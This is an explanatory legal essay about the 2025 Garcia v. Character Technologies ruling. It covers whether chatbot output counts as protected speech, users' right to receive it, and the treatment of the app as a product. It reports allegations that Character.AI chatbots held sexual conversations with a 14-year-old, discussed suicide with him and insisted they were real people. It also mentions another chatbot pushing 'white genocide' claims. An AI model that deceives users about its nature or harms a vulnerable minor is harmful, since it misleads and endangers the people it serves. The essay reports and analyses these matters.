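# Is chatbot output speech? The First Amendment ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

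## What was the court asked to decide?

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. In the 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, Florida, had to consider whether it applies to text generated by a large language model (LLM). An LLM is an AI system that is trained on text and produces new text in reply to what a user writes. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado that filed a brief supporting the plaintiff, described the case as the first in the United States on how the First Amendment applies to generative AI.

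### The lawsuit

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had used Character.AI for about ten months. The app lets people exchange written messages with "Characters", chatbots that play fictional figures, celebrities or roles such as an interviewer. He talked mostly with Characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed the developer's model. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and strict product liability, which holds the seller of a defective product liable even if it was not careless.

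Garcia made design claims, about how the company built the app, and content claims, about what its Characters said. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises her complaint. It alleges that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed Characters to imitate human habits such as stuttering and appearing to type. The content claims concern sexual conversations with a child and remarks about suicide. A missing age check is harder to describe as speech than a Character's reply, which is at least made of words, but Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim in the suit.

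The order dates the boy's death to February 2025, a misprint for February 2024. The same page dates events five days earlier to February 2024, and Garcia had sued by that autumn. In the *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, she said her son had died "last year".

The company filed its motion to dismiss in January 2025. Such a motion asks the court to end a case before the parties have gathered evidence. The judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether they add up to a plausible legal claim. The judge does not have to accept legal conclusions presented as facts. So the company could not win by showing that its chatbots were safer than Garcia alleged, or by bringing in engineers to explain how they had shaped the model's replies. It had to show that the law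 defeated her suit even if her account was accurate. A defendant who loses such a motion can raise the same defence again once there is evidence.

### How a private lawsuit raises the First Amendment

The First Amendment restrains only the government, but it can limit a lawsuit by a private citizen like Garcia because a court that awards damages is using state power to enforce state law. The Supreme Court settled this point in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama city commissioner had sued the newspaper for libel over an advertisement. Otherwise, a state could use damages awards to suppress speech that it may not ban by statute.

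The constitutional defence then has two stages. Speech is *covered* if the First Amendment applies to it at all. It is *protected* if the Amendment then defeats the law or lawsuit in question. Libel shows the difference. A newspaper's accusation against a public official is covered, so the official must prove that the paper knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the official proves that, the accusation is not protected and the official can collect damages. Garcia could therefore win even if a court held that chatbot output is speech.

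The First Amendment leaves a limited number of categories of speech unprotected. Incitement is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Obscenity is sexual material that meets a strict test of offensiveness and lack of serious value, though states can restrict minors' access to sexual material somewhat more than adults'. True threats, fraud and defamation are also unprotected. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* (2025), by the media law scholar Clay Calvert, reports the company's position that Garcia was attacking "expressive content", which the First Amendment presumptively protects from tort liability unless it falls into one of the unprotected categories.

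This is why First Amendment coverage mattered so much to the case. If the output is speech, ordinary carelessness is usually not enough to make the company liable for what the words conveyed, so Garcia has to fit her case into a narrow exception or show that her claim concerns something other than the words. If the output is not speech, the judge can apply the same negligence and product liability rules that apply to a car seat.

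### The rights of listeners

In its reply brief, quoted in Bomboy (2025), *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Character Technologies argued that listeners have a First Amendment right to receive speech "regardless of its source". On this view the court did not need to decide whether the speaker was the model, the company, its engineers or the user who had set up the Character. Calvert thought the argument critical because it offered the judge a way to avoid that question, the hardest in the case. The company did not argue that its chatbots have rights. It also did not rest its case on the chatbots' words being its own speech, probably in part because a company that claims authorship of such conversations invites the question of why it should not be held responsible for them.

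The company cited *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate spending in elections. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote there that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers". The line helps the company less than it seems to, because it comes from a concurrence, a separate opinion that does not bind lower courts. Scalia was also defending the rights of corporations, which he described as associations of individuals, and the case did not require him to consider text without a human author.

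Volokh, Lemley and Henderson had worked out a fuller version of the theory two years earlier, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They begin with the rights of the companies that create AI models, which they find a difficult question. Companies choose the training text and use human feedback to encourage some answers and discourage others, which is a little like running a newspaper. But the model also produces sentences that nobody at the company wrote, saw or could have predicted. They mention that the law professor Dan Burk likens AI text to patterns in clouds, which people may find meaningful although nobody made them to mean anything. They think this comparison goes too far, since companies design models to produce text that people will understand. They leave the question of creators' rights open because they believe users' rights make it unnecessary to answer.

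Their argument about users runs as follows. Courts usually justify free speech by what it does for democratic self-government and the search for truth. Both depend on people being able to hear and weigh ideas, so the right cannot belong to speakers alone. The Supreme Court has in fact relied on listeners when the speaker's own claim was weak or doubtful, and the paper picks out three lines of cases:

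- **Commercial advertising.** In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976) the Court protected the advertising of prescription drug prices, reasoning that the protection belongs to the communication, "to its source and to its recipients both".
- **Corporate speech.** In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) it protected spending by corporations on a referendum campaign, partly because the public has an interest in access to debate.
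- **Foreign propaganda.** In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) it struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The sender could be a foreign government, and the Court relied on the rights of the addressee.

Volokh and colleagues argue that readers can gain at least as much from an AI program as from these sources, so the same protection should apply. They also give the example of dead authors, who courts have said have no constitutional rights. A state that banned Machiavelli would still plainly violate the rights of living people who want to read him.

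*Lamont* is the best of these precedents for Character Technologies, because the Court did not need to find that the sender had any rights. The other two are weaker support, and Volokh and colleagues concede in a footnote that the interests of speakers also help to justify protection for corporations and advertisers. Advertisers, corporate boards, foreign propagandists and Machiavelli also all wanted to communicate something, even where the law gave them no right to, so none of these examples settles the case of an LLM. To protect LLM output, the theory has to treat the value of the words to the reader as sufficient on its own. Volokh and colleagues openly accept that step and reject the view of the scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, who would limit the right to hear to communications that humans generate.

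Their main illustration is also quite different from Garcia's suit. It is a hypothetical state law restricting AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion or climate change. Hardly anyone would want such a law to escape First Amendment review, so the example makes a strong case that the amendment must cover AI output at least sometimes. But it does not help a judge decide whether a company must pay for harm that its product did to a child. That question belongs to the second stage, protection, for which Character Technologies needed other authorities.

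### Songs, games and television

Character Technologies relied on several decades of failed lawsuits against the media. Courthouse News reports that its motion cited suits blaming suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims," the company's lawyer wrote.

The best-known Osbourne case ended in 1988, when a California appeals court held that the lyrics were not incitement and that a dead teenager's parents could not sue over them. In *Watters v. TSR* (1989), a federal judge in Kentucky ruled against a mother who blamed Dungeons and Dragons for her son's suicide, holding that the First Amendment protects the game's publications whether people read them for information or entertainment. According to midwesterncitizen in *When Chatbots Talk*, judges in these cases reasoned that liability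 would chill creative work and make publishers pay for what audience members independently chose to do.

Courts also rejected suits over violence against others. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), in a federal court in Florida, a teenager who had killed a neighbour joined his parents in suing the television networks, alleging that years of violent programmes had addicted him. The judge dismissed the case, saying that the most sensitive or insensitive viewers should not determine what everyone else may watch. Plaintiffs also lost suits over a Tupac Shakur album (*Davidson v. Time Warner*, 1997), a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing (*Wilson v. Midway Games*, 2002), and the games, films and internet material that a killer had consumed (*James v. Meow Media*, 2002).

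Plaintiffs lost repeatedly in these cases, and *Zamora*, a 1970s lawsuit involving a young viewer and an allegation of addiction, particularly resembles Garcia's. But the cases do not all rest on the Constitution. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida cites *James* and the appeal in *Watters* for a point of tort law, that ideas, words and pictures are not "products" for which a seller is strictly liable. More importantly, in every case a person had written the song, the script or the rule book. Dungeons and Dragons is the closest in form, since its players improvise a story in character much as Character.AI's users do, but the mother in that case was suing over published books. The judges in these cases could start from the premise that they were dealing with speech, while Character Technologies still had to establish that its chatbots' output was speech.

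Finally, the company argued that a win for Garcia would have a "chilling effect" on the whole young industry, because developers would hold back lawful output for fear of being sued and the public would receive less of it. Garcia wanted safety measures as well as money, and Calvert notes that the changes she sought would make the chatbots less engaging and less lifelike for everyone. How much other users would lose depends on the remedy. An age check would require adults to give up some time and privacy, while an order that Characters stop sounding human would change what every user reads.

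Garcia objected that the company could not invoke its users' rights. Courts ordinarily refuse to let one party rely on the rights of people who are not in the case. Permission to rely on them is called third-party standing. Judge Conway sided with the company on this point.

### Garcia's reply

Garcia's main answer was that the First Amendment doesn't cover the chatbot's output. Her lawyers argued that words are speech only if they reflect a human intention to communicate, and that an LLM has no such intention. It computes which words are likely to come next and assembles a reply from them. On this view, the output is a set of "probabilistic computations", a phrase Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes from her brief, and the app is a kind of parrot. The complaint drew here on a 2021 paper about LLMs by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues,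 who warned that people readily assume a text in their own language expresses somebody's intention, even when nobody meant anything by it.

Like Garcia, Volokh and colleagues write that AI programs have "no self to express" and that readers supply the meaning. They therefore look to the reader's rights, whereas Garcia concluded that no speech had occurred. She also argued against the listener theory on the grounds that a listener's right derives from a human speaker and that none of the defendants had claimed the Characters' words as their own. If she is right, the phrase "regardless of its source" can excuse a court from identifying the speaker, but there must still be a human speaker.

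She relied for the requirement of intent on *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the flag-burning case, in which the Supreme Court asked whether the protester had meant to convey a particular message and whether onlookers were likely to understand it. The company replied that this test is for expressive conduct. A court needs it to tell whether an act such as burning a flag carries a message, it argued, but words are "pure speech" and do not have to pass it. The company could also quote the federal appeals court whose decisions bind judges in Florida, which had written that "speech is speech, and it must be analyzed as such". It added that conversations with Characters resemble exchanges with computer-controlled figures in video games and with other people on social media, both of which the First Amendment already protects. Conway would accept that the *Johnson* test is for conduct, but not the conclusion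 the company drew from that.

The company also accused Garcia of asking the court to be the first to rule that AI-generated speech is "categorically unprotected", as quoted in MLex's *Character.ai, Google files replies to dismiss US case over teen suicide* (2025). Some of her arguments were that broad, but she did not need such a ruling to survive a motion to dismiss. It was enough if the company failed to show, on the facts in her complaint, that the First Amendment barred her claims.

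Garcia's other authority was *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), a case about a cat named Blackie. His owners had trained him to make sounds resembling human speech and were collecting contributions from the public on the streets of Augusta, Georgia. The city required them to buy a business licence, and they sued, claiming among other things that this infringed freedom of speech. The same federal appeals court ruled for the city. In a footnote, it declined to consider the cat's own rights because Blackie was not a "person" protected by the Bill of Rights, and in any case his owners did not need to assert his rights for him, since he could "clearly speak for himself". Garcia's lawyers compared the chatbot to the cat. They argued that the First Amendment defence fails without a person as speaker, and that the defendants "cannot have it both ways".

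Character Technologies dismissed the precedent as "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote", Bomboy reports, and pointed out that the footnote does not address listeners' rights. The company had the stronger argument on that narrow point. Nobody in *Miles* had claimed that passers-by had a right to hear Blackie, so the court had no reason to decide whether they did. The case supports the view that a chatbot has no First Amendment rights of its own, and Conway later cited it for that in a footnote, but the company had never argued otherwise.

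## What did Judge Conway decide, and on what reasoning?

Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida heard oral argument on 28 April 2025 and signed a 49-page order on 20 May, which was filed the next day. She dismissed one of Garcia's claims and let the rest go forward. In about eight pages of free-speech analysis, she allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' rights, but found that the company had not yet shown that those rights were at stake, because it had not explained why its LLM's output is speech.

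Conway addressed only whether the First Amendment covers the chatbot's output. She did not decide whether it would defeat Garcia's claims if the output were speech, so the many failed suits against broadcasters and game makers did not help the company as it had hoped. She cited several of them in her free-speech analysis, but only to show that audiences have First Amendment rights and that games can be speech.

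### Relying on the users' rights

Conway took her test for third-party standing from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kowalski v. Tesmer* (2004). Courts usually don't let a party rely on other people's rights, because they assume that whoever holds a right has the best reason to defend it or leave it alone. A party may rely on someone else's right if it has a close relationship with that person and something hinders the person from protecting their own interests. In *Kowalski*, two Michigan lawyers wanted to assert the rights of poor defendants who might one day become their clients. The Court held that the lawyers failed both parts of the test because they had no relationship with these defendants, who could raise the issue themselves, as some had already done without a lawyer.

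The Supreme Court relaxes the test in some First Amendment cases, and also where enforcing a rule against the party in court would indirectly violate other people's rights. Sellers are the usual example of the second kind. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), an Oklahoma beer vendor challenged a state law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Court let her argue that the law discriminated against her young male customers. In *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), the Court let a lecturer contesting his conviction for giving contraceptives to an unmarried student assert the rights of unmarried people.

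Conway compared Character Technologies to the vendor and the lecturer. Garcia wanted to restrict the company's distribution of its app, so the company could argue on behalf of the people who would lose access to it. Conway did not ask separately whether anything kept those users from defending themselves, and the vendor cases allowed her to skip that question. Justice Clarence Thomas criticised these cases in a separate opinion in *Kowalski*, listing *Craig* among the decisions in which the relationship was "at best remote". But he wrote only for himself, and *Craig* still binds trial judges.

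The comparison with *Craig* has a limit. Nobody in that case doubted that young men in Oklahoma had a right to equal treatment, and the dispute was over whether the vendor could invoke it. In Garcia's case the right itself was in dispute, so Conway wrote of the users' "purported" right to receive the app's "speech", and put the word speech in quotation marks.

In a footnote, Conway cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta, Georgia* (1983), a talking-cat case from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, for the point that a chatbot is not a "person." The footnote has no bearing on the listener theory, because people could have a right to read a text whose source has no rights. The law professor Eric Goldman called the footnote a strawman in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*.

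### How is a chatbot like a video game?

Conway let the company assert its users' rights, but it still had to show that Garcia's suit affected those rights, which meant convincing her that the output is speech. The company had quoted the Eleventh Circuit's line that "speech is speech", but that line is about how to treat speech once a judge has identified it, not how to identify it. Conway wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

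Conway thought the company's comparisons with video games and social media missed the point. She wrote that her decision depended on *how* Character.AI resembles media that the First Amendment covers, not on *whether* it does. She cited two Supreme Court decisions as examples of the reasoning she wanted.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court said that games communicate ideas, as books, plays and films do. They use familiar devices such as characters, dialogue, plot and music, and features of their own, such as the player's interaction with a virtual world. The Court explained this in only a few sentences because California had conceded that the First Amendment covers games. *Brown* therefore explains why games are covered but gives little guidance on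 what a new medium must have to qualify for protection.

The other decision was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws applied to, but it also explained that Facebook makes expressive choices when it selects and ranks posts for its main feed under its own standards. Conway quoted this opinion by joining two sentences that appear a page apart. The first is about cable operators, who express something by choosing which channels to carry. The second is about law schools that had to admit military recruiters and were not expressing anything by hosting interviews. Both concern hosting other people's speech, which a chatbot does not do, but Conway used them for the more general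 point that protection depends on whether somebody is engaged in expression.

Conway's demand for more than a resemblance has support elsewhere in *Moody*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, whom Conway did not cite on this, wrote that it is not enough for an activity to seem "roughly analogous" to a familiar one, and that courts must look at how it actually functions. The majority was slightly more accepting of analogies, saying that comparisons with old media can be useful even if imperfect, though settled principles are better guides.

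Conway said that the company had not meaningfully advanced its analogies, but she did not say that they fail. The company can still offer a fuller account of, for example, how a conversation with a Character communicates ideas through dialogue and plot.

### Do words have to be expressive?

Conway agreed with the company that the intent requirement Garcia relied on belongs to the test for expressive conduct, which courts use for acts with significant non-speech elements. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), a man had taped a peace symbol to a flag. The Supreme Court explained that it had to decide whether his act was communicative because he had not used printed or spoken words.

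The test is meant to determine whether conduct is similar enough to speech to deserve First Amendment protection. Judge Conway reasoned that if being expressive is what makes conduct similar to speech, then speech, including pure speech, must be expressive too. The company had not wanted this conclusion. She cited an Eleventh Circuit school case in which the judges said it did not ultimately matter whether a student's act was pure speech or expressive conduct.

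This sets a lower bar than the one Garcia proposed. Conway did not require a specific message. She quoted a judge in another circuit who had written that for pure speech "a particularized message has never been required". She also accepted, from an Eleventh Circuit case about the design of a beachfront house, that a message may be unclear or open to interpretation. But she required the company to show that its chatbots' words express something, whereas the company had assumed it was enough that they were words. The order gives no general test for when words are not expressive. Instead, Conway turned to a Supreme Court justice's remarks about AI.

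### Justice Barrett's question

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* and wrote a separate opinion about the difficulty of judging a law as a whole when it applies to many different kinds of software. A function of a platform gets First Amendment protection, she wrote, only if it is inherently expressive. She went through several ways of moderating posts:

- **People make the choice and software carries it out.** Employees decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, and they build an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects this even if the algorithm does most of the deleting, because it implements a human choice to exclude a message.
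- **Software follows the user's tastes.** An algorithm shows each person whatever it predicts that person will like. The constitutional answer "might be different" here, Barrett wrote. The majority had also set such feeds aside in a footnote.
- **An LLM makes the judgement.** The owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave it to the LLM to work out what is hateful. Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then made an expressive choice.

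She did not answer her own question. She said that technology may weaken the connection between what a platform does and a human being's right to decide which ideas to express. She added that the facts of a case could undermine or vindicate a company's claim, and that the analysis is "bound to be fact intensive".

Conway called this opinion "instructive" and found that Character.AI's output "appears more akin to" moderation by an LLM than to an algorithm that implements a human choice. She did not explain the comparison, but it is easy to reconstruct. The company's staff train the model and give it general directions, as the owners in Barrett's example tell the tool to remove hateful posts, but nobody at the company chooses the reply to a particular message. A user who sets up a custom Character supplies a name and a description, but Garcia's complaint alleges that such Characters rely mainly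 on the company's programming and training data.

Those allegations are also the part of the comparison that evidence could change. Records of how engineers shaped the Characters' replies, or evidence that users largely determine what their own Characters say, might bring the output closer to Barrett's example of software that carries out a human decision.

The comparison also changes the company's question. Barrett was discussing a platform's right to choose what it carries, and for that right it clearly matters whether a person did the choosing. Character Technologies had relied on an audience's right to receive speech "regardless of its source". If that theory is correct, the absence of a human choice is not a reason to deny coverage. Conway's use of Barrett's question makes sense only if listeners' rights are limited, at least roughly, to words that express a human choice. She never states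 this assumption, and it is the largest unargued step in the order.

After saying that she was not prepared to hold that the output is speech, Conway cited one decision, *W.W. v. Orlando Health*, issued two months earlier by another judge of the same court. That judge had found no binding authority on the legal issue before her and a split among the non-binding decisions, and she declined to dismiss the plaintiff's allegations while the case was "in its infancy". The citation suggests that Conway meant her own conclusion to be tentative. The company was asking her to end the case at the start, on a question that no higher court had decided, and she treated the uncertainty as a reason to let the case continue.

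### The app as a product

The company also argued that Garcia could not sue it for strict product liability because Character.AI is a service. Florida law does not define "product" for this purpose, and the legal restatement that the state's Supreme Court follows gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, as they did in the cases over Dungeons and Dragons and violent games, but they disagree about software platforms. Conway cited a California state judge who had found Facebook more like a service, and a federal judge there who had allowed product claims over particular features of social media apps.

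Conway modeled her reasoning on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court decision about a person hit by a Lyft driver. The plaintiff claimed that the ride-hailing app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea or expression in it. Conway also cited a 2024 recommendation in a suit against the dating app Grindr, which treated a missing age check as a design choice. The recommendation is weak authority, as she acknowledged in a footnote, because the parties ended the case before the judge adopted it.

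She applied the same division to Garcia's complaint. She counted as design allegations the chatbots' human mannerisms and the lack of reporting tools, an age check and a filter for indecent material. She wrote that the boy may have come to harm through his conversations, but that those conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

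This lets a large part of the case proceed whatever the answer to the speech question. A jury can find that the company should have kept a 14-year-old off the app without finding that any particular reply was wrongful. The lack of a button for reporting a disturbing conversation also concerns the software around the output. The human mannerisms are harder to classify, because the dots that make a Character appear to be typing belong to the interface, but "Uhm" and a written stutter are part of the output. A filter for indecent material is also software, but deciding whether it is needed requires looking at what the Characters write. Conway listed all of these as design allegations and did not sort them further.

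### Which claims survived

Conway gave separate reasons for most of the claims:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Proceeds | The app is a product so far as the claim concerns its design |
| Negligence | Proceeds | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Negligence per se (breach of a protective statute) | Proceeds | Neither side properly argued whether the sexual messages count as simulated sexual activity under a Florida law protecting children |
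| Failure to warn | Proceeds | Garcia alleges that she would have stopped her son from using the app had she known its dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | Proceeds | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people, and the boy allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Proceeds | The defendants allegedly received subscription fees and personal data, and it is too early to say whether access to the app was adequate payment |
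| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not "outrageous" in Florida's strict sense, and it was directed at the son when his mother was not present |

The wrongful-death claim also went forward. Google remained a defendant, both as the alleged maker of a component and for allegedly aiding the developer. Conway dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case at Garcia's request. The two founders had also argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Conway allowed them to raise that objection again after 90 days, once Garcia had gathered evidence on it.

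The product ruling is not enough to support all of these claims. The deception claim depends on Characters saying that they were real, and the claim under the child-protection statute depends on sexual messages. Conway attributed the deception to "anthropomorphic design decisions", but much of the evidence for it would still be the Characters' own words. If a court later holds that the output is speech, the company will have a much stronger First Amendment argument against these two claims than against a claim about age checks.

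### Two common misreadings

Several early accounts reported that Conway had ruled against protection for chatbot output. Maruccia, in *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected by First Amendment*, wrote that free speech protections "cannot apply to a chatbot" under her ruling. The law firm Mintz, in *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles*, wrote that she had "ruled for the first time" that an AI model's output is not protected speech. Akin Gump, another law firm, titled its 2025 account *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*.

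Conway was not prepared to hold, on the complaint alone, that the chatbot's output is speech, which is different from holding that it is not speech. The confusion may come partly from where the words "at this stage" appear in the order. They are in the section's heading and in the sentence before its conclusion, but not in the concluding sentence, which is the one Mintz quotes. Goldman expected the defence lawyers to read the qualifier as an invitation to change Conway's mind at summary judgment, a later stage at which the judge considers the evidence.

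Other accounts were more careful. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that Judge Conway had "declined to rule" on the question. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a critical article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said only that her answer "might be no".

The other misreading favours the company. Payne (2025), in the Associated Press report *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments...*, correctly qualified the ruling with "at least for now", but also wrote that Conway had found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech. Conway found only that the company could assert such a right on their behalf. If she had found that users have the right, she would have had no reason to then ask whether the output is speech.

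## Did she get it right? The case for and against treating chatbot output as speech

Critics attacked Conway's reasoning within a day of the order's filing. In June 2025 several organisations wrote briefs supporting an interlocutory appeal, an appeal before the case has ended. The court declined to accept the briefs, but they contain the most detailed criticism of her speech analysis. One came from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a nonprofit that litigates for free speech. Another, CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), came from two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, trade groups for technology companies, wrote a third. Google, a defendant in the case, belongs to NetChoice, and CDT takes donations from technology companies.

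The trade groups warned that uncertainty about the status of AI output could deter investment. That is a reason to want an early answer from a higher court, but it doesn't help decide what the answer should be.

TLPC, the Colorado law clinic, had filed its brief supporting Garcia in March 2025 on behalf of three youth organisations. *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Encode, 2025) lists American technological leadership among Encode's aims, so not all of the company's opponents opposed AI. Several legal scholars also doubt that AI output is speech, and some had published before Garcia sued.

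### Does Justice Barrett's question fit a listener's claim?

Barrett's question was about a platform's own choices, while Character Technologies relied on its users' right to read. FIRE points out that Barrett wrote only for herself and went beyond the facts of the case. Conway was therefore free to ignore the opinion, but that doesn't make it wrong for her to find it useful. More damagingly, CDT and EFF argue that the right to receive information does not depend on whether its producer has First Amendment rights, or on whether the information is "inherently expressive". If they are right, Barrett's question has no bearing on the claim Conway had to decide.

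The two steps of the order are arguably consistent, since it was fair to ask whether there was any speech for the users to receive. Calvert, writing again for AEI, described this question as the problem the company still faced.

Conway assumes, without saying so, that listeners' rights extend only to words that express a human choice. This view is coherent, and Manheim and Atik hold a version of it. As Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*, hearing a tree fall in a forest does not turn the crash into speech. But a judge who adopts this view has rejected the company's theory and should explain why.

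The precedents do not settle the matter. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) collects eight Supreme Court decisions on the right to receive information, including decisions that protect a householder's right to receive religious leaflets at the door and a man's right to keep obscene films at home. Barthold admits that some of the eight offer weaker support than they appear to. The film case rests partly on privacy, and only four justices joined the main opinion in a case about school libraries. He also admits that the Court has at times treated the right to hear as completing somebody's right to speak. In response, he cites a 1986 opinion in which four justices said that the First Amendment serves the public's interest in a wide range of ideas "wholly apart from the speaker's interest in self-expression".

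People produced the material in all eight cases, so the cases are no closer to an LLM than the precedents in the 2023 paper by Volokh and colleagues. CDT and EFF have the same problem when they cite *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), where the Supreme Court said that people who claim a right to listen need a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". They write that chatbot users have such a connection to the speaker "or information", but they added those last two words themselves, and those words are the point in dispute.

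In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a blog post published the day after the order was filed, the law professor Jane Bambauer read Conway as saying that chatbot output isn't expressive because it gives people what they are looking for. She replied that a superhero film is still speech even if Disney makes it purely to give audiences what they will pay for. The example refutes the idea that words become less expressive because they please someone. It doesn't address Barrett's other worry, that no person made the choice, because people choose the lines in a Disney film whatever their motives.

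Bambauer also noticed that Conway, in the product liability part of the order, referred to "ideas or expressions within the app". This is slight evidence of inconsistency, because Conway was adapting the reasoning of the Lyft decision there and was not deciding what counts as expression.

### Where is the human expression?

TLPC's brief made the same argument from human intent as Garcia did. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, defended the argument to Bloomberg Government, saying that developers set some rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own".

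Law professor Peter Salib develops this argument further in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, which Mark and Scher cite. A general chatbot can produce almost any opinion, including many that its makers and users have never considered. Salib reasons that its answer is not the speech of the person who asked, just as a human expert's answer would not be. Nor is it the company's speech, just as a child's remarks are not her parents'.

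TLPC also drew an analogy to copyright, which American law denies to works without a human author. The analogy is weak because the First Amendment protects some things that copyright doesn't. For example, the Supreme Court has protected the advertising of drug prices, though nobody can copyright a price.

CDT and EFF reply that several people's expression goes into a chatbot's output, and they trace it from the start of development to the finished conversation:

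- **Training.** Developers select the training text, and workers often label it. The company may also write a specification of what the model should and should not say.
- **Feedback.** People rate draft answers by the company's criteria. A company could tell them to favour answers critical of abortion, for instance, and the finished chatbot would reflect that.
- **Instructions.** Developers can tell a chatbot to avoid a topic or to push one. The brief's example is the chatbot of the social media company X, which raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.
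- **Prompts.** A user who asks for a poem about trees or a polite email to a noisy neighbour is using the chatbot to express herself.

CDT and EFF treat readers' right to receive the output as a further interest.

The evidence of developer expression is strong for a chatbot's general character and the subjects it refuses to discuss, but weaker for any particular sentence. CDT and EFF answer that a developer's control need not be complete. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, could not have known everything it would reply, because it often quoted the user's own words. But Weizenbaum wrote the rules that produced each reply, and nobody at Character Technologies wrote rules of that kind.

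Barthold instead cites the 1995 *Hurley* decision, which protected the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade even though they let in nearly every group without editing its message. He also mentions Jackson Pollock, who did not know exactly where his paint would land. Both examples show that loose control can be enough, but in both, people meant to show the result to an audience. The marchers had messages of their own, and Pollock could look at a canvas before he exhibited it, whereas a chatbot company sends out each reply without seeing it.

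FIRE draws support from Garcia's own complaint, which alleges that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every Character. The judge had to accept that allegation as true on a motion to dismiss. Garcia could answer that a carmaker controls the design of its brakes without expressing anything through them. Still, her lawyers were arguing both that the company was responsible for the Characters' words and that nobody had spoken them. The company's position had a similar problem, because the defendants raised only their users' rights, as FIRE concedes in a footnote. It is hard to fault Conway for giving little weight to developer expression that the developer had not claimed.

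The argument from users' prompts works well for the poem and the email. CDT and EFF extend it to "implicit" direction, as when somebody tells a chatbot about their distress and it responds with comfort. That extension would make a troubled child partly the author of the replies that allegedly harmed him, which is an odd basis for a defence against his mother's lawsuit.

Mark and Scher take a middle position. They expect courts to protect LLM text as human speech made with a tool, but not as the LLM's own speech. Their view carries some weight because they work for AI safety organisations and want the government to be able to restrict dangerous models, so a finding of no protection would have suited them better. They predict that a court would not be swayed by the unpredictability of LLM output, but they do not otherwise resolve the case of a user who asks an open question and gets an answer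 she did not foresee.

A looser test would not require finding an author. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* proposes that expression need only be "communicative in character", which chatbot output plainly is. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, asks whether the output conveys ideas. On that view, posts, images and reviews are speech, while car alarms and GPS directions are not. Mei's test at least keeps the First Amendment from covering every machine that emits words. Amanda Peters, whom Mei names among the scholars who disagree, argues that an AI may look like an editor and still not serve the values for which the First Amendment protects editors.

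### What would follow from each answer?

Much of the criticism is about what governments could do if AI output were not speech. Volokh asked whether Florida's legislature could ban ChatGPT from criticising Governor Ron DeSantis. Bambauer repeats the example and answers, "Of course not". FIRE imagines a government making AI systems erase the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from their answers to students.

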